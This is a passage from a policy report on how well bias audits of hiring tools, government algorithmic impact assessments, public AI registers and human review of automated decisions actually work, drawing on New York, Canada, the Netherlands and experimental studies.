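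Wright and colleagues propose removing most of this discretion by basing the law's coverage on a system's purpose, so that it covers any tool that scores or ranks job-seekers, however the employer says it uses the score. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach. California's privacy rules have much the same weakness as New York's, because each business decides for itself whether its reviewers do enough to exempt it. An outsider who finds no notice on a business's website cannot tell whether the business decided correctly.

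### Why a bad audit can cost more than no audit

The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is then 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

The figure 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on hiring. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a procedure has a disparate impact, meaning that it puts a group at a disadvantage, even if unintentionally. The rule does not settle whether an employer has broken the law, since a court could find discrimination at 0.85 or accept a good justification for 0.75. But a published ratio of 0.6 would help anyone preparing a lawsuit.

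Local Law 144 requires employers to produce this evidence but does not protect them once they publish it. An employer with a bad result might therefore prefer to break the city's law. If it estimated a 1% chance each year of paying the maximum fine, not publishing would have an expected cost of $5,475 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may be advising employers not to publish.

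Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad audits. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed people in the auditing industry. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. Yet of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

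The auditors were speaking from memory about clients they didn't name, and auditors stand to gain from a stricter law. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of the published audits they collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish poor figures. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study held about 30 ratios each, covering races, sexes and combinations of the two, and an audit needs only one low ratio to count towards the 53%. Some employers probably do withhold audits, but nobody can say how often.

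Employers' incentives have also changed since 2023. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) directed its staff in 2025 to close most pending cases that rested on disparate impact alone, as Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* reports. In October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule withdrawing much of the guidance behind the four-fifths rule, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Employers might have become more willing to publish because a bad audit is now less likely to bring a federal investigation, although individuals can still sue. The collection by Gerchick and colleagues ends in November 2024, too early to show any such change.

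### What the published audits measure

An employer can follow the city's rules and still publish a ratio from which readers learn little about its own hiring. Missing data is the most common reason. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 women whose sex was not recorded. The auditor would still report 0.8, although the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, a rate of 0.33, and the true impact ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.5 = 0.67.

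Missing data can also make a tool look worse than it is. If the tool had advanced all 20 of those women, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues give a general formula for the range of possible rates. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and we assume that another *x* applicants with no recorded group all belong to it, the group's selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

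Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, the applicants without this data far outnumbered those with it. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the applicants with missing data can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%.

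Auditors can't fill the gap by estimating people's race from their names, because the city forbids inferred data. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports left out a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

The city also lets employers that use the same tool combine their records in one audit, which helps small firms that have too few applicants for reliable statistics. But employers set different pass marks, and a large pool can hide one that produces unequal results. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The other employers in the pool have 900 applicants of each sex and advance half of both. The combined rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.95, close to parity.

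Readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same underlying results in reports on HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The pooling rule may well permit this, but an applicant who reads one of these firms' audits learns little about how that firm treats people like her.

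About 16% of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there isn't enough real data. Some of the test data had no evident connection with applicants. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so an audit of them will tend to show little bias however the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

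The prescribed measure can mislead even when the data are complete. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Among 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each might score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

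The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so none of these figures help an applicant wrongly rejected because of her age or a disability.

### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She described an "education-first approach" and said that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

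The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These involved, among other things, the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors and how the companies posted results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

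All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of firms that had published audits, so they were probably among the more diligent employers in the city. The reviews provide almost no evidence about firms that had not published any, including those that may be using a covered tool in secret.

To find out why complaints were so rare, one could start with the telephone line. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of them went astray and never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stronger enforcement.)

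Better call routing would help only people who know they have something to complain about. The department's web page invites reports of employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice, but applicants learn about the tool from the notice. If an employer uses a tool without sending a notice, its applicants are unlikely to discover that it broke the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, seek technical advice and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

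The first part of this reply is weak because, under null compliance, a regulator that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations whether or not they are common. The point about resources is fairer, because the city created a new duty and provided no money to enforce it. Sources disagree about how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

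The department has become much more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and priorities that include algorithmic decisions. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and Levine has announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

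So far, this has not led to a prominent case about hiring tools. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws that the department enforces but names no employer penalised under it. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that the department and two other city agencies warned in October that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a violation. That rules out one defence, but an employer can still decide that its tool is outside the law. The mayor has also proposed letting workers and non-profit groups sue over unlawful business practices. It is unclear whether the proposal would cover Local Law 144. If it passes and does, enforcement would depend less on one department.

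### Whether discrimination rose or fell

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer. To find out, researchers would need to compare how applicants fared before and after July 2023, including at employers that publish nothing. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers often replace the posted audit with each new one. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but it is unclear whether the study will cover rejected applicants.

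Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. At least a few firms seem to have done this. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

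Whether applicants gain when an employer drops a tool depends on what replaces it. If a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women is replaced by managers whose choices produce a ratio of 0.65, women are worse off. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so the public would see only that there is one fewer bad audit.

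## Do impact assessments and public registers control government systems?

Local Law 144 relies on private employers to decide whether they have anything to disclose. Governments have placed similar duties on their own agencies, which use software to assess eligibility for benefits, rank child-protection cases and check passport photos. Some agencies must complete an impact assessment before they launch a system, and others must list their systems in a public register. Auditors who have looked at how agencies comply have often found that they decide for themselves what to report and that few people check. This is despite the fact that agencies ought to be easier to control than employers, because auditors and legislators can demand to see their files.

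### How Canada's assessment works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets administrative rules for the federal government. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. Under the secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Unlike a business in California, a department therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

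The assessment is an online questionnaire that the department answers about its own system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed, for a maximum of 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting the people affected or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of these mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

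| Impact level | Score | Human involvement | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None required | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | None required | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | People must intervene at set points and make the final decision | The department's deputy head, its top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | As for Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

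Other duties grow with the level. At Level II, the department must have at least one qualified expert review the system, or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level IV, it must either have at least two experts review the system or publish the specifications in such a journal, and it must also have a plan for carrying on if the system becomes unavailable. Few of the laws on private deployers require such a fallback.

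Suppose a department wants software to decide benefit claims, and the department's answers give the system 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. This puts the system at Level III, where an official must make every final decision. If the department also gets 62 mitigation points, just over 80% of the maximum, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II and can refuse claims without human involvement. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. The department may really have the safeguards it claims, but it scores itself and has a strong incentive to reach the 80% threshold.

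The weighting is also odd, because questions about a system's effects, including those on people's rights, health and finances, carry at most 52 points, slightly fewer than questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on its effects and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Severe effects on people are therefore not enough by themselves to require a human decision, although any real system would also score some points elsewhere.

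Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a department that hasn't found out whether a decision is reversible can get a lower score than one that knows it's irreversible.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It must publish the second version and update it on a schedule or when the system changes.

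### How many assessments departments have published

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024. Departments have published more since, including one for facial recognition in the passport programme, published in August 2025 and available on the Open Government Portal.

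Twenty-two assessments is a small number for a whole federal government, but, like the count of bias audits in New York, it isn't a compliance rate, because the number of systems that required an assessment is unknown. That number should be easier to find here than in New York, because the government could order every department to list its systems and then compare that list with the list of assessments.

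An impact assessment that appears after a system launches can't help the people whose cases the system has already decided. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges, though the report was a consultation document and did not represent the government's official view. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a requirement to approve the results as well as complete and publish them.

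The Treasury Board can take any measure that federal financial law allows in response to non-compliance, but the directive does not require a department to switch off a system that has no assessment. A US federal rule goes further by requiring agencies to end non-compliant uses.

### What the public registers contain

Agencies have to do less for a register than for an assessment. They describe each system, and the description creates no further duties. Counts from different registers aren't comparable because governments use different definitions of the systems covered.

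| Register | Latest count | Main known gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 125 records, April 2026 | The government's deadline covered only tools that departments had identified |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 descriptions, June 2026 | In October 2024, only 5% of government AI systems were on it |
| New York City, Local Law 35 | 86 tools, for 2025 | Agencies report on themselves, and the city has no complete inventory |
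| New York State inventory | 19 programs, December 2025 | Known systems are missing, including facial recognition |

The UK government introduced its standard in 2021 and made it mandatory in 2025 for central departments and the public bodies attached to them. It promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the government kept this promise.

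That is real progress, but the promise excluded the attached public bodies, and a department that had overlooked a tool could still keep it. The article is also friendly and promotes a network of experts that has worked with the government to revise the standard. An independent check would have to start from a source such as contracts, rather than the departments' own lists.

**The Netherlands.** The Dutch government created its algorithm register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using algorithms wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up 40% from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. But coverage is patchy. Amsterdam has 69 entries and the small island of Schiermonnikoog has one, while Maastricht and Dordrecht have joined but published nothing, and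 Gouda hasn't joined.

In October 2024 the national audit office found that just 5% of the government's AI systems were on the register (Dutch News, 2024). An audit office spokesman said agencies had an incentive not to classify systems as risky, because they could then avoid the EU's stricter rules. The share is probably higher now, though the growth in entries doesn't prove it, since agencies have also been adopting new systems. The Dutch data protection authority considers the register incomplete and wants registration to be compulsory for government, according to Privacy-Web.

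Some ministries have set modest targets for publishing their algorithms. The economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) told parliament that by the end of 2025 its organisations would publish all their high-risk AI systems and at least one "impactful" algorithm each, if they had any. Impactful algorithms include tools that select people for checks. The rest of these would follow by March 2026. The health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) also aimed for one impactful algorithm per organisation in 2025 and the remainder in 2026.

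A published entry may not contain an assessment. The impact assessment field is blank in one Algorithm Register entry for software that checks residents' online applications to their municipality. The municipality was still developing the system, so it had time to fill in the field before launch.

A more serious example is iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), the audit office's answers to parliament, reports that the police had never carried out a data protection impact assessment of the system and had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used.

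The police did have other safeguards. They supported their choice of characteristics with objective information, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination, and prosecutors reviewed the justification for each profile. The auditors judged that the general privacy risk was partly under control. An agency can therefore take some care without doing an assessment. But prosecutors who review profiles one at a time could easily miss that the profiles together lead police to stop one group too often. A system-wide assessment should look for that kind of effect.

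New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39, including the buildings department and the housing authority, reported no tools. In November, Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) still described this list as the latest.

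An agency must report a tool only if the tool uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make decisions about policies, and materially affects the public. The agency decides whether a tool meets these criteria, so when it reports zero tools, outsiders cannot tell whether it has none that qualify or has wrongly excluded some. Local Law 144 creates the same problem, known as null compliance.

Some entries are informative. The city's children's services agency describes a model that predicts which children under investigation face the greatest risk of severe harm. Its quality team can review only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and it uses the model to choose them. Neither the reviewers nor the caseworkers see the scores. A parent who read this entry would learn what the tool does and that it doesn't decide whether she keeps her child, but not whether it had selected her case,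 how often it is wrong, or whether it selects some ethnic groups more than others.

### What the New York audits found

The New York State Comptroller has audited how state and city agencies govern their own AI. His April 2025 audit covered the state's AI policy and the agencies for motor vehicles, prisons, transport and services for older people. It found no inventory of the AI in use, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. None of the four agencies had periodically audited its AI for accuracy and bias. The prison agency used software to monitor inmates' phone calls, and its contract included nothing to reduce the risk that biased results would lead to unnecessary investigations.

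The state's policy was eight pages long and had two sentences on managing bias. The Comptroller objected that it let agencies decide what counted as responsible use (Bay News 9, 2025). The Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, had exempted its facial recognition system from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied. The Comptroller recommended that the department and the technology office review the system together.

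The state published its first inventory eight months later. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported anything, for a total of 19 programs. The motor vehicles department had listed two tools, but not the facial recognition system it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police were absent from the inventory, although contract records showed that they used Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency had listed.

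Some of these omissions may be lawful. Agencies can ask the technology office to withhold a tool for privacy or safety reasons, and the office did not disclose how many had done so. Its director told legislators he guessed the list was shorter than it should be, but the office hadn't independently validated the entries. California's reporting has similar gaps to New York's. Its agencies reported no high-risk uses of AI, despite public controversies over several programs.

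New York City did somewhat better in the Comptroller's follow-up audit of August 2026. An audit in 2023 had found that agencies had to report some uses of AI but had no rules on how to use it. Since then, the city has defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative tools, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a risk-assessment process. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. It still had no requirements for approving tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

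The Comptroller repeatedly raised the concern that so much depended on the agencies themselves. Risk assessments were voluntary or advisory, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city also had no formal process for complaints from the public. Its technology office replied that it was reviewing the findings and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report. That is a weak answer, because a longer list may mean fuller reporting, wider use of algorithms, or both.

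To try to fix this, the City Council passed a law requiring the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six posts for the office, but had announced nothing more about its work by the time of City & State's report.

### Does disclosure discipline agencies?

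Supporters of disclosure expect that officials who must describe a system's data and likely effects may notice problems in time to fix them before launch, and that outsiders can object afterwards if the description is public. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that earlier disclosure could have reduced the harm from some past failures, such as the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020 and favoured private schools. Struycken, then a Dutch justice minister, told parliament that publication in the register was an essential part of protecting citizens' legal rights.

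Outsiders do use the lists. New York Focus could not have shown that the state's inventory was incomplete if the state had not published it. The inventory also disclosed that the Labor Department matches job-seekers with vacancies using Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. At a hearing, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked the technology office's director how he was managing such risks, and he answered that the Labor Department was responsible. The department said it had completed a risk assessment but did not say whether the lawsuit had led it to take further precautions.

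Disclosure in this case led to a pointed question but no visible change for job-seekers. The state later weakened one of the checks involved when its revised policy of June 2026 dropped a rule requiring certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to conduct their risk assessments with the technology office.

Documented cases in which an assessment or register entry led an agency to change or abandon a system are hard to find. *Designing transparency for government AI* names no British tool that a department altered because of its record, and New York Focus names none in New York. But successes would often go unrecorded, which weakens this as evidence of failure. A Canadian department that completes the questionnaire during design and drops the project because of the result never reaches the stage at which it must publish, so the assessments on the portal come from projects that went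 ahead.

Despite the failures, there have been some smaller improvements. New York's children's services agency updated its child-protection model in 2025 and stopped collecting identifying information for it. The agency disclosed this in its register entry but did not say that the reporting duty had prompted the change, which may have been routine maintenance. After public sessions in Queens libraries, the city's technology office improved the register, though not necessarily the tools, by adding questions to its annual report. The new questions cover how autonomously each tool works and how often agencies use it.

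Outside scrutiny has a clearer record of changing what agencies do. New York's technology office revised its AI policy in March 2025 in response to the Comptroller's findings, and the state then produced its first inventory, though a poor one. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary motion led the economics ministry to register new high-risk AI systems immediately. Audits can also find faults that a register entry would not reveal. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* MyCity website concluded that the site's chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. A register entry could have accurately stated that the chatbot answers residents' questions without warning them that the answers might be wrong.

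A duty to publish is weaker still if readers can't find or use what an agency publishes. Since February 2025, Australia has required federal agencies to post statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers found that many of them were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

On this evidence, a register alone does little to control agencies. It is more useful as a starting point for auditors, who can compare it with contracts and budgets and then test the systems. Canada's assessment works more like a control, because a high score changes what the department must do even if no outsider reads the assessment. The portal's entry for passport facial recognition, for example, carries the labels "Peer Review" and "Gender-based Analysis Plus", which suggests that the department went beyond the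 questionnaire. But a high score protects claimants mainly by requiring an official to make the final decision, which helps only if the official notices when the system is wrong.

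## Do human reviewers catch bad automated decisions in experiments?

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If reviewers correct 40% of the errors but wrongly reverse 3% of the correct decisions, they fix 200 errors and add 285 new ones, raising the total to 585.

These reviewers catch two in five of the system's errors and wrongly reverse 3% of its correct decisions. Because the system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, they introduce more errors than they fix.

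### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Out of *N* decisions, reviewers remove *N* × *e* × *c* errors and create *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r* new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

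In the example, the reviewers catch errors in 2% of all decisions (0.05 × 0.4) and mistakenly reverse 2.85% (0.95 × 0.03). To break even, they would have to catch 57% of the errors, or mistakenly reverse only about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

The same reviewers can help with a poor system and do harm with a good one:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
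| 1% | 100 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 |

These reviewers break even at an error rate of about 7%. In practice, *c* and *r* would probably change with the system, because people who see fewer errors may check less or defer more.

For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. The reviewers in the first example override 485 decisions, of which only 200 (41%) needed it. The number of overrides doesn't show whether they helped, though a log of 485 might look like evidence of diligent oversight.

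Counting errors also treats every error as equally bad. Wrongly rejecting a good job applicant, which takes away her chance of the job, does more harm than wasting an hour of an employer's time on an interview with a weak one. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if each error corrected did at least 1.43 times as much harm as each error created (285 ÷ 200). This is a reason to have people review rejections more closely than acceptances, even if the reviewers make some mistakes.

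A reviewer who is less accurate than the system will struggle to meet the condition. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, uses a hypothetical medical tool that is right in 90% of cases, and doctors who are right in 80%, to raise the question of how often the doctors could tell which of the tool's outputs were wrong. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and doctor and tool make mistakes independently, they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. The tool will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about eight. A doctor who overrides the tool whenever she disagrees with it will reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the tool, she needs some way of recognising the eight cases in which she is right and it is wrong.

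### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias mainly lowers *c*, the share of errors that reviewers correct. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition that separates two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a benefits officer approves a false claim that the software missed. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice, such as by refusing a valid claim that the software flagged as suspicious.

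The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *r*, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes this aversion as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm still outperforms the available human. Experiments have also found algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

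The same reviewer can accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, so reviewers don't have a single level of trust that training could raise or lower. A general warning to be more sceptical may lead them to reject more outputs of both kinds, increasing both *c* and *r*. Whether the warning helped would depend on which increased more and on how often the system was wrong.

### Doctors with wrong advice

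Some of the most precise estimates of automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. The clinical results in this section predate 2025, so they involve older systems, but people's habits may not have changed.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians examined MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. In this randomised crossover study, each clinician worked both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance.

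That percentage is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of the scans, and we can't tell from it whether they did better or worse with the AI. If assistance had cut their errors from 100 to 60, automation bias would account for about 27 of the remaining 60, and patients would still be better off. The result does show that many of the system's mistakes went uncorrected even though a qualified person read each scan.

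An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

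| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have been right about 71% of the time, slightly more often than the suggestions, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If the suggestions had been 95% accurate and the very experienced radiologists had behaved in the same way, they would have lowered accuracy to about 80%.

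Real radiologists would probably follow a 95% accurate system more closely, so the last estimate may be too pessimistic. The experiment also had an unusually high error rate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, and even the best group missed over half.

### Large errors and small ones

In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova tested whether reviewers catch the worst mistakes, in an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university. They summarise their findings in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs. The students read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could get a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their recommendations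 were almost identical.

When students could adjust the recommendations, they were less likely to adjust those with large errors than those with small ones. They also tended to make smaller changes to the least accurate ones. This was true whether the recommendation came from the model or from people. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed to act as an emergency brake.

This probably has more to do with what the students could see than with laziness. If a pupil with a profile typical of strong pupils did badly in the test, a model that relies on the profile will make a large error, but a student who reads the same profile will find the model's estimate reasonable. Large errors often come from unusual cases, which a reviewer can't recognise without information that shows they are unusual.

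On average, the students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss after a recommendation from the model was not statistically significant. This earlier evidence therefore supports the claim that review fails to help more strongly than the claim that it does harm. The participants were also students guessing test scores rather than officials accountable for refusing a benefit.

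The experiment also found that students chose the model over equally accurate people 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendation unchanged. This rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. In-Mind reports that the public similarly feels more comfortable with AI when a person is involved. Adding a reviewer may therefore increase a system's use without improving its decisions.

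### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether professionals prevent a system from discriminating, a question closer to the AI Act's oversight rule. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers collected the data in 2023 and first published the results in 2024, so this too is earlier evidence.

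The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then used age, education, income and an interview score to train models to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version for each task used only these facts. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

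Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system, and 477 had advice from the generic system. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The advice was unusually transparent. The professionals saw a grade for each characteristic, an overall grade, and a table of what the system favored. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the others that the fair system would avoid this.

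The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either very often, choosing the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the overall grades differed by two steps, the widest gap. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary, reports that people were just as likely to follow either system but omits this low rate, so a reader could easily think that professionals deferred to the systems. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the original conference paper, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

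Ignoring the advice was expensive. The table compares the applicants whom the professionals chose with those whom the systems recommended.

| | No system | Generic system | Fair system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' choices, units repaid | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| System's recommendations, units repaid | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters' choices, correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| System's recommendations, correct sums | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

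Without a system, the professionals did no better than chance, and having advice didn't improve their results. The systems' advantage is probably exaggerated, because they graded people from the same group of 528 they were trained on, and the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

**Gender.** Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. On one estimate, they chose the woman about 54% of the time when she and a man were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair system. The two accounts of the experiment differ on the generic system's effect. The conference paper says that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The fuller report says that the system reduced the bias against men overall, and that the bias reversed into bias against women among male professionals.

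The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. German professionals were already biased against Italians, and the fair system, which ignored nationality, did not remove that bias. A fair system can't stop its user from discriminating if she can see the applicant's nationality and is free to disagree with the system.

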